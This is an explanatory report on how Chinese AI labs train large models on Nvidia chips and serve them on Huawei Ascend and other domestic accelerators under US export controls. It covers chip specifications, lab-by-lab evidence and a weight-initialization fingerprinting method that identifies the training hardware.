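# Training AI models on one vendor's chips and running them on another's under US export controls

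## Training, inference, and the chips and software they run on

Since 2025, several Chinese AI companies have trained their largest language models mainly on accelerators from Nvidia, the American market leader, then run some or all of the finished models on Chinese accelerators, especially Huawei's Ascend line. Accelerators are chips designed for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of an AI model's computation. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Huawei calls its own NPUs. Here, "the split" means training a model on one vendor's chips and serving it to users on another's. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and analysts disagree about what the split means for that policy.

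A lab can train a model on one vendor's chips and run it on another's because the two tasks place different demands on a chip, so a chip that performs poorly at one can be adequate for the other. The lab can also copy the trained model, which is a large file of numbers, to any machine.

### One model, from pre-training to inference

Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. There are billions of them, and together they determine which token (a word or a piece of a word) the model predicts next in a text. In pre-training, the long first stage, the parameters start out random and thousands of chips adjust them in steps, using trillions of tokens. In each step, every chip runs a slice of text through the model, compares the predicted tokens with the real ones, and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The chips then combine their corrections,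 apply them, and begin the next step from the same updated parameters.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the job: about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two on the way forwards and four on the way back. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, applies it to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained it on some 35 trillion tokens, with about 48 billion parameters at work on any one token, and 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion comes to roughly 10²⁵ operations. (This is good to an order of magnitude at best, since the rule leaves out several kinds of work, communication among them.)

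LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters in total. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of each layer consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Processing the same text with every parameter working on every token would have taken about 33 times as much arithmetic. Most large Chinese models now have this design. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the V3 model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, with the router choosing 8 of 256 experts in a layer. The design reduces arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Because the experts are on different chips, tokens also have to travel between chips and back at layer after layer.

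DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train V3, which would take a cluster of 2,000 chips about 58 days. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Allen points out that this figure covers only the final successful pre-training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

In pre-training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next. Cunningham notes that one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands, and restarting from a saved copy adds to the delay. Even when nothing breaks, the chips spend a good deal of time exchanging data. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) puts communication at over 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of conventional servers. Huawei sells an alternative to those servers, so the figure may be high, but nobody disputes that communication takes a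 large share of the time.

Post-training then turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Some of it is fine-tuning, which further adjusts the parameters on a smaller, more select set of examples. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Adjusting the parameters still requires tightly synchronised chips, but separate copies of the model can write the attempts independently, and that writing takes up most of the time in modern reinforcement learning.

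Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, so there are no corrections to pool. An operator loads a copy of the model onto enough chips to hold it and run it at a reasonable speed, then adds copies as the number of users grows. If a machine fails, the requests on that copy fail, but the other copies keep running. A large service may use as many chips as a training run, but in groups of dozens or hundreds that work largely independently.

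### Four properties of an accelerator

An accelerator consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and its hardware, the memory sits this close because thousands of tiny wires connect it to the logic, far more than a circuit board could carry.

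Chip makers advertise arithmetic speed in petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), or million billions of operations per second. This figure means little without the number format, because halving the bits in each number, for example from 16 to 8, roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia also often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the operations. Real workloads mostly can't use this, so the realistic figure is half the advertised one.

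The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends on how much memory each chip has. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3's weights take up 671 GB, which requires at least nine chips with 80 GB each or six with 128 GB. Processing prompts takes additional memory.

Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units, measured in terabytes per second. If it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle.

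The links between chips matter most when a model is too big for one chip, as today's models are. A maker of weaker chips can also catch up a little by linking more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks into a system that software can treat as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72 chips. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, puts the combined speed of those 384 chips at 300 PFLOPS.

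### Prefill and decode

When a user sends a prompt, the chips first process all of it (prefill) and then write the answer one token at a time (decode). Each new token depends on every earlier one. To avoid repeating the calculations for those earlier tokens, the chips save two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. Prefill creates the entries for the whole prompt, and each decode step reads the cache and adds one entry. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, and it has to fit in the same memory as the parameters.

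Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode. Suppose a single chip that does 1 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth could hold all of DeepSeek's model. For each new token in decode, the chip would fetch 37 billion active parameters, one byte each, and do about two operations with each. The memory could deliver those 37 GB about 108 times a second, while the arithmetic units could do the operations about 13,500 times a second. With one user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

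When the same chip reads a 4,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the parameters. The arithmetic takes about 0.3 seconds. Fetching takes at most 0.17 seconds, even if the tokens together use every expert and the chip has to fetch all 671 GB, because it fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token that needs it.

Operators narrow the gap during decode by answering many users at once, so that one read of the parameters serves the whole batch. Batching has limits because the chip must read each user's KV cache separately and because larger batches make each user wait longer for each token.

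Because the two phases are so different, big services often run them on separate chips. Zuo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek served its models on H800s, using units of 32 chips for prefill and units of 144 for decode, with the KV cache passing from one to the other. DeepSeek also kept old KV caches and reused them when a new prompt began the same way as an earlier one. As a result, 56.3% of incoming prompt tokens needed no new calculation, and each prefill chip could take in 9,213 tokens a second while calculating only 4,026.

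Huawei has built the distinction into its products. The Ascend 950PR and the Ascend 950DT have the same logic die but different memory. Xu presented the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, as a chip for prefill, and the 950DT as one for decode and training, which both need high bandwidth to memory and between chips. Epoch AI gives another reason for the split, which is that Huawei is short of HBM. The 950PR probably doesn't contain any HBM in the ordinary sense, which leaves more for the 950DT.

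Training involves an enormous amount of arithmetic and a constant exchange of data between chips, so weakness in either slows it down. Xu's grouping of training with decode is therefore consistent with Zuo and colleagues' description of training as typically compute-intensive and decode as often bandwidth-limited.

### The software stack

A chip needs a software stack to run a model's code. The stack consists of libraries, compilers and drivers that translate operations such as matrix multiplication into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's stack is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks).

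Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN have much the same layers. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that is not specific to any vendor. PyTorch hands each operation to a vendor library, which holds a kernel for it. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation and is tuned to one kind of chip. A runtime puts the kernels in order and manages memory, and at the bottom a driver controls the hardware. On Ascend chips, an adapter called torch_npu redirects PyTorch's requests from CUDA to CANN.

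Published weights can be used on any vendor's chips. They are a list of numbers with a short description of how to combine them, and a matrix product comes out the same on any chip, apart from rounding. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out these operations, are written for particular chips. An Nvidia kernel will not run on an Ascend, so developers have to write an equivalent and make it fast. The same goes for the code that splits a model across chips and moves data between them.

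The number format is a partial exception. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose values are closer together near zero and further apart away from it. The Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 arithmetic but does support INT8, whose 256 values are evenly spaced. To run DeepSeek's models on a 910C, engineers first convert the numbers to INT8. This conversion, called quantization, can lose some accuracy if done carelessly. The 950 series handles FP8 directly.

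People disagree about how much work this takes. Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, write that CANN's adapters make porting "almost friction-free". Allen thought that moving all of DeepSeek's work from CUDA to CANN would probably take years, and blamed a lack of compatible software for the low use of Ascend chips that customers had already bought. The claims differ somewhat in scope, since getting one finished model to run is a much smaller job than moving everything a lab does.

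### The chips

The table gives the speed of each chip on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity.

| Chip | Arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 2.0 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 2.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4.5 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4.5 | about 260 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
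| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1.5 (INT8 only) | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.8 to 0.9 | 112 or 128 | 1.4 or 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.8 to 1.0 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | up to 2.0 |
| Cambricon, Kunlunxin, cloud companies' own chips | varies | varies | varies | varies |

The Hopper rows come from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet and H200 specifications. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) and B300 datasheet give totals for eight-chip machines, so the table shows one-eighth of each total. The B300's speed without sparsity is from Lockwood's technical notes on AI hardware. The 910C's memory and link figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and its INT8 speed follows from the efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues.

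The 950 chips come in several versions, which Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists from Huawei's white paper. In the keynote, Xu promised 144 GB of memory for the 950DT, but the product pages for Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* and *Atlas 650E Server* both show the 96 GB version. The chips in the 650E work out at 0.8 PFLOPS each, compared with the 1 PFLOPS Xu announced.

The newer Ascends are, on paper, slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, but rather more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has over four times the arithmetic speed of the best 950DT and about twice its memory bandwidth. The specifications alone therefore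 suggest that Huawei's disadvantage should be smaller in decode than in training, though measured performance also depends heavily on the software.

The last row groups chips from several Chinese companies. Cambricon, a chip designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham. Kunlunxin grew out of the search company Baidu, and other Chinese internet companies design chips for their own data centres. These chips differ in software, links and number formats, so a lab can't simply pool them into one training cluster, but it can give each kind its own inference work.

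The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia first responded by selling versions that met the limits, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, which is an H100 with slower links between chips. Washington blocked the H800 too in October 2023. Chinese labs still get Nvidia chips, some bought while sales were legal and some smuggled since, but not as many as they want. They can also buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. The labs are therefore short of Nvidia chips but not of all chips, and they have to decide which stages of training and running a model most need the Nvidia ones.

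## Which labs train on one vendor's chips and serve on another's

Chinese labs are fairly open about which chips run their models but much less open about which chips trained them. Running a model on Huawei hardware is good publicity in China, where the government has asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Naming the training chips can draw attention to a supply of chips that the US might cut off. So companies usually announce their serving chips themselves, while much of what outsiders know about training comes from US officials and journalists' unnamed sources.

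Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for evidence of which chips were used to train roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They searched the models' documentation, code and papers, and found nothing for at least 40% of the models. The chips they could identify were usually Nvidia's (1,581 of the 3,876 models searched), which dominate among both Chinese and American developers.

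In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied ads they had collected for Epoch AI in June 2026 from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They reasoned that a company has to tell applicants which skills it needs. Some ads asked for experience with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and others for experience with Ascend or Cambricon chips. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess was that Chinese labs often run inference on domestic chips but "rarely" pre-train their large models on them, though the labs may use them for post-training large models and training small ones. This is only a guess, because a job ad can show that a company works with a chip but not how many it has, and the ads didn't show how much computing power the labs rent abroad.

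### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has the fullest record of any lab, starting with V3, which the company says it both trained and served on Nvidia's H800s. DeepSeek named the same chip for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025.

On January 27, 2025, Huawei announced that its cloud platform, ModelArts Studio, was offering DeepSeek's R1 on Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, the service used a distilled R1, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Huawei didn't name the chip, but Yuchen Jin, an outside engineer, thought it was the 910C. Huawei, not DeepSeek, ran the service, and since DeepSeek had published the weights, any cloud company with suitable chips could have done the same without asking DeepSeek.

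DeepSeek itself began to accommodate Chinese chips later that year. When it released V3.2-Exp on September 29, 2025, Huawei, Cambricon and a third Chinese chipmaker, Hygon, had software ready to run the model almost at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025). DeepSeek published kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, a higher-level language less tied to Nvidia.

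DeepSeek went further with its next big model, V4. Chipmakers normally get to test a major model before its release so that it runs well on their hardware at launch. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek gave Huawei a prerelease copy several weeks ahead and gave none to Nvidia or AMD. This was a marked change, because Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with training V3, according to the chairman of the US House select committee on China. Reuters did not learn why DeepSeek made the change. The early copy is evidence that DeepSeek meant to run V4 on Huawei chips, but it reveals very little about which chips DeepSeek used for training.

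The main claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips comes from a senior Trump administration official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026, two months before the model came out. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports the official's allegation that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs of this before release. The official would not say how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond. Wu and colleagues found a DeepSeek job ad for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which supports the location but not the chips. Stronger evidence came in November, when the research group UnemploymentLabs found numerical traces in V4's published weights that match Blackwell, as The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports.

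DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Gizchina noted that DeepSeek did not name the training chips. Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for some of the training, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify a stage of training, so Huawei and the US official could both be right. The explanation that fits best is that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Huawei's Ascend chips for part of the post-training. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them.

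The evidence on serving is much firmer. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said at the launch it expected to cut V4-Pro's price later in the year as Huawei made more Ascend 950s. That would make little sense unless DeepSeek planned to run the model on them. In July, a leaked transcript quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculated that that many chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's inference at the time and much of its post-training.

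On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, and confirmed that V4.1-Flash was already handling large volumes of user traffic on Ascend 950s. The code also supports Nvidia GPUs with the label "SM100", which denotes the Blackwell generation, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The release included about two hours of live production data comparing an Ascend 950DT system with a Blackwell one, according to *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. So DeepSeek serves its models on both vendors' chips, but it is unclear how it divides the traffic between them.

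DeepSeek may also come to use a mix of vendors' chips for training. It is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, according to AFP in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If that is accurate, training on Nvidia chips and serving on Huawei's was DeepSeek's approach in the V4 period rather than a settled policy.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant

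Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, which Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises. No single Chinese cloud company had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two. It then served K3 largely on Nvidia's H20, a weaker Hopper chip designed for the Chinese market.

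Moonshot therefore trains and serves K3 on Nvidia chips, but uses different generations for each. As with a split between two vendors, this keeps the best chips for training. Moonshot also had little chance to serve K3 on Chinese chips, because large servers that use them came with waits of up to six months, and demand for K3 was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours.

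Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and used others in Thailand to train its models. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, and Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the servers cannot explain K3, because at the usual eight chips each they hold only 256 chips. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 GB300s could finish a pre-training run of K3's size in about five days, and at that rate 256 similar chips would need more than two and a half years. Experiments, post-training or serving are more likely uses for the rented servers. US officials and press reports have accused both DeepSeek and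 Moonshot of getting some of their Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, is closer to a true split between vendors, though the training half is partly guesswork. On December 3, 2026, it unveiled M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. MiniMax says in its technical report that it optimised M4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on the Zhenwu M890, an accelerator from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. This disclosure concerns inference, though headlines such as Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) could suggest that MiniMax also trained M4 on Huawei chips. The headline results come from tests, so they don't show how much of MiniMax's paid service runs on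 either Chinese chip.

The best evidence of which chips MiniMax trains on concerns M4's predecessors. MiniMax disclosed that it used 512 Nvidia H800s for M1, its 2025 model, and UnemploymentLabs matched the weights of M3, from 2026, to Blackwell. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on building M4 and gave the model 50 points out of 100.

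Evidence on Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, is thinner still. UnemploymentLabs matched one of its models, Ling-3.1-flash, to Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, but there is no comparable evidence on the chips Ant uses for serving. It is too early to say that Ant trains on one vendor's chips and serves on another's.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The large internet companies can afford to train outside China. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, using high-end Nvidia chips in data centres owned by non-Chinese operators. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, adds that DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China. Companies that train abroad and serve Chinese customers from data centres in China split the work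 between countries as well as between chip vendors.

Alibaba is the clearest example. In May 2026 it announced that Bailian, its cloud platform for Chinese customers, was offering servers for training and inference that each hold 128 of Alibaba's M890 chips. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, confirmed on November 19 that Bailian serves models on domestic chips. He also said that Alibaba was already training the next generation of its Qwen models on T-Head chips, according to ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Qwen4-Max had gone on general sale three days earlier, so he presumably meant its successor.

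If Alibaba can do this for all of a large model's training, it will no longer be training on one vendor's chips and serving on another's. But there is reason to wait for the finished model, because Wu, like Huawei with V4, did not specify which stage of training he meant, and he had a product to promote. Alibaba had announced nine days earlier that it would list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

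ByteDance uses Nvidia chips for serving too. Wu and colleagues found an ad for an engineer to speed up its main inference system using CUDA and an Nvidia-only software library. Another ad, from its research division Seed, gave preference to people who had worked with Ascend or Cambricon chips, for training as well as inference. Neither ad states how much of the work runs on each vendor's chips.

On December 5, 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed, said that the company had pre-trained Seed-OSS, a family of open models from 2025, on domestic chips and would later train larger models on them. Chinese labs supposedly keep pre-training for Nvidia chips, but Seed-OSS has only 36 billion parameters, which puts it among the small models that Wu and colleagues named as an exception. ByteDance evidently still wants foreign capacity as well. According to UDN's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026),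 Bloomberg reported that new US controls had held up its plans for its largest data centre outside China, and that banks were reconsidering a $1.2 billion loan for it.

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, came closest to describing the split in its own words. It was trying to reassure investors after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips through overseas data centres and shares in Chinese cloud companies fell. On November 18 its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that Tencent's cloud business mainly ran inference, and that its more efficient models needed only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said on the same call that the new rules would probably slow the training of Tencent's next model. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports both statements, which can both be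 true only if Tencent's training depended on US chips abroad in a way that its serving did not. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* mentions a recent deal between Tencent and the American cloud company Oracle, which is consistent with this.

### Z.ai, Meituan and China Telecom

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying out domestic chips for the earlier stages of training by June 2026. Ríos and colleagues found Ascend chips mentioned in the lab's own training documents for only one notable lab, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Z.ai says in its job ads that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably between a tenth and a hundredth of the size of Z.ai's largest models, so it is weak evidence of how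 those were trained.

Z.ai's serving is hard to assign to any vendor because 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on its customers' own infrastructure, according to Wu and colleagues. These customers, which include government bodies and state-owned companies, already have chips or buy their own. For most of its business, then, Z.ai does not choose the serving chip alone, and the same model may run on several vendors' hardware.

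Meituan reports no split between training and serving vendors. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It has not named the chips but says each has less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 series. Cunningham thinks they are most likely Huawei's older 910B or something comparable.

China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet company, makes a similar claim for Xing4.1-Preview, which it released in early December 2026. According to Global Times, it used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for every stage from pre-training to inference, and it streamed a live view of its training system for three days in late November. The livestream is unusually direct evidence, but only that the chips were busy. Xing4.1 uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, compared with about 48 billion for LongCat and 104 billion for Kimi K3. By this measure, the models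 that Chinese companies say they trained wholly on Chinese chips are still smaller than the best ones trained on Nvidia chips.

Meituan and China Telecom, which were not among the six companies whose ads Wu and colleagues read, make "rarely" seem slightly less certain than it did in June. After DeepSeek's December release, Deutsche Bank analyst Tenny Song still held that large-scale pre-training needs leading foreign chips, according to UDN.

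### American labs that mix vendors

American labs mix chips too, although no export rule keeps them from buying Nvidia's best. Anthropic and OpenAI each have public links to Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips across different generations of their models, according to Ríos and colleagues. Neither company discloses which chips trained which model, so it is hard to tell whether a particular model was trained on one vendor's chips and served on another's. Google trains on its own TPUs, and in 2026 it split their eighth generation into one chip for training and one for inference, much as Huawei did with the 950DT and 950PR. The likely motives are commercial. Demand for accelerators exceeds supply, a second supplier helps in bargaining with the first, and a chip designed for one kind of work can be cheaper for that work. Some Chinese labs would probably use different chips for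 training and serving even if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, but the controls limit their choice, so they often serve models on whatever chips they can get instead of picking the best chip for each job, as American labs can.

The table sets out the Chinese companies' hardware and how well the evidence supports each entry.

| Lab | Training chips | Serving chips | Strength of evidence |
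|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800; a distilled R1 on Ascend in Huawei's cloud | Strong: DeepSeek and Huawei disclosed this |
| DeepSeek (V4, V4.1) | Probably Nvidia Blackwell, with some Ascend | Ascend 950 and Nvidia Blackwell | Training: moderate (US official's allegation, Huawei's statement, traces in weights). Serving: strong (DeepSeek disclosed it) |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | Nvidia, including Blackwell | Largely Nvidia H20 | Moderate: press reports, a US official's allegation, traces in weights |
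| MiniMax (M4) | Unknown; M3 probably on Blackwell | Ascend 950DT and T-Head M890, at least in tests | Training: weak. Serving: MiniMax disclosed the tests, not the share of traffic |
| Ant (Ling-3.1-flash) | Probably Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | Unknown | Traces in weights only |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Nvidia abroad; next generation on T-Head | Domestic chips, at least in part | Nvidia: press reports. Domestic chips: Alibaba's statements |
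| ByteDance | Nvidia abroad; domestic chips for Seed-OSS | Nvidia, perhaps with Ascend and Cambricon | Nvidia training: press reports. Seed-OSS: ByteDance disclosed it. Serving: job ads |
| Tencent | US chips, some of them abroad | Domestic chips, at least in part | Tencent's statements, with the training side implied |
| Z.ai | Domestic chips for GLM-Image; unclear for large models | Mostly customers' own hardware | GLM-Image: Z.ai disclosed it. Large models: weak |
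| Meituan (LongCat 2.0) | Over 50,000 domestic accelerators | No split reported | Meituan's account, which Cunningham finds technically feasible |
| China Telecom (Xing4.1) | Ascend 910C | Ascend 910C | Press reports and a livestream of the training system |

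## How the training hardware of a published model can be identified

When a lab doesn't name its training chips, outsiders have to infer them from what it has published. Ríos and colleagues audited models on Hugging Face using a program that searched for terms associated with particular chips. They treated "CUDA" as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, and "CANN" or the Chinese name for Ascend as strong evidence of Huawei's. Where the program found only weaker signs, they used a language model to decide. The audit couldn't identify the chips for over 40% of the models.

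The audit probably makes Chinese chips look rarer than they are. Published code often mentions CUDA because most users will run the model on Nvidia chips, whichever chips trained it. Some reports of training on Ascend appear only in Chinese-language announcements, which the program did not search. Closed models are no better documented, since Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of them.

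A model's weights can provide evidence of its training hardware that does not depend on the lab's own account. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small nonprofit, worked out how to extract this evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on November 12, 2026. The paper is the source of the Blackwell matches for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant.

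### How a chip arranges the starting weights

Before pre-training, software gives every parameter a starting value that looks random, a step called initialization. A formula produces these values from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A GPU fills a large table of weights by dividing the work among many threads, or workers, that run at the same time. The seed gives each worker its own list of numbers, and the workers take turns filling positions in the table, so the number of workers determines where each number goes. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) illustrates this with DePue's example of 48 workers and 40 workers. With 48, worker 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81, and position 49 holds a number from worker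 9. The two tables match only in the first 40 positions, where each worker places its first number. In DePue's example, only 6% of the values land in the same place.

When PyTorch initializes a large table on a real Nvidia chip, it uses 2,048 threads for each streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the processing units that make up the GPU. The total number of threads therefore depends on how many SMs the chip has.

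| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H800, H100 SXM, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If the threads take turns exactly as in the example, thread 1 puts its second number in position 270,337 on an H100 and in position 303,105 on a B300. Anyone who knows the seed and can still see enough of the starting values can therefore work out how many SMs the chip had.

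### Finding the starting values after training

Training changes most of a model's starting weights beyond recognition, but not all of them. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text. The rows for those tokens can keep their starting values almost exactly.

The other weights keep only a faint resemblance to their initial values, but it becomes clear when there are enough of them. A correlation of 0.01 means nothing between two lists of a few hundred numbers, but across 25 million numbers it is about 50 standard deviations, or 50 sigma, from what chance would typically produce. *SeedPrints*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, supports the idea that initialization has lasting effects. Its experiments, which identify seeds rather than chips, found that the seed gives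 an untrained model slight biases in its predictions that remain detectable throughout training.

DePue did not know the seed or the thread count for any of the models, so he searched for both together. For each combination, he generated the starting values and compared them with the published weights. A wrong seed or thread count gives numbers unrelated to the real starting values. He tried about 6 trillion combinations, then tested the best one on weights he had left out of the search.

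A 7-sigma match has about a one in 800 billion probability of occurring by chance, so 6 trillion attempts should produce several. DePue estimated that the best chance match would be about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reported was 20 sigma, so chance is not a serious explanation for these matches.

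### What DePue found

All four labs moved from Hopper to Blackwell within about seven months, judging by the release dates of the models.

| Lab | Earlier model matching Hopper | Newer models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, 148 SMs); V4-Pro (April 2026, 152 SMs) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, 152 SMs); Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, 152 SMs) |
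| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, 148 SMs) |
| Ant | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, 152 SMs) |

The best evidence concerns DeepSeek, because DePue could test the match on real chips. He ran unmodified PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Of the remaining 24 rows, 16 correlated closely with the B300's output and training had partly altered the other 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. An H100 could not reproduce V4-Flash's rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values from V3, which the B300 could not.

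Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DeepSeek used the same seed for both models, so the seed cannot account for the difference between them. Changing the seed by one broke the matches. DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 of the surviving rows he tested from Kimi K3.

He then checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched 152 SMs. Nvidia's technical report says the company used GB200s for one phase of the model's training.

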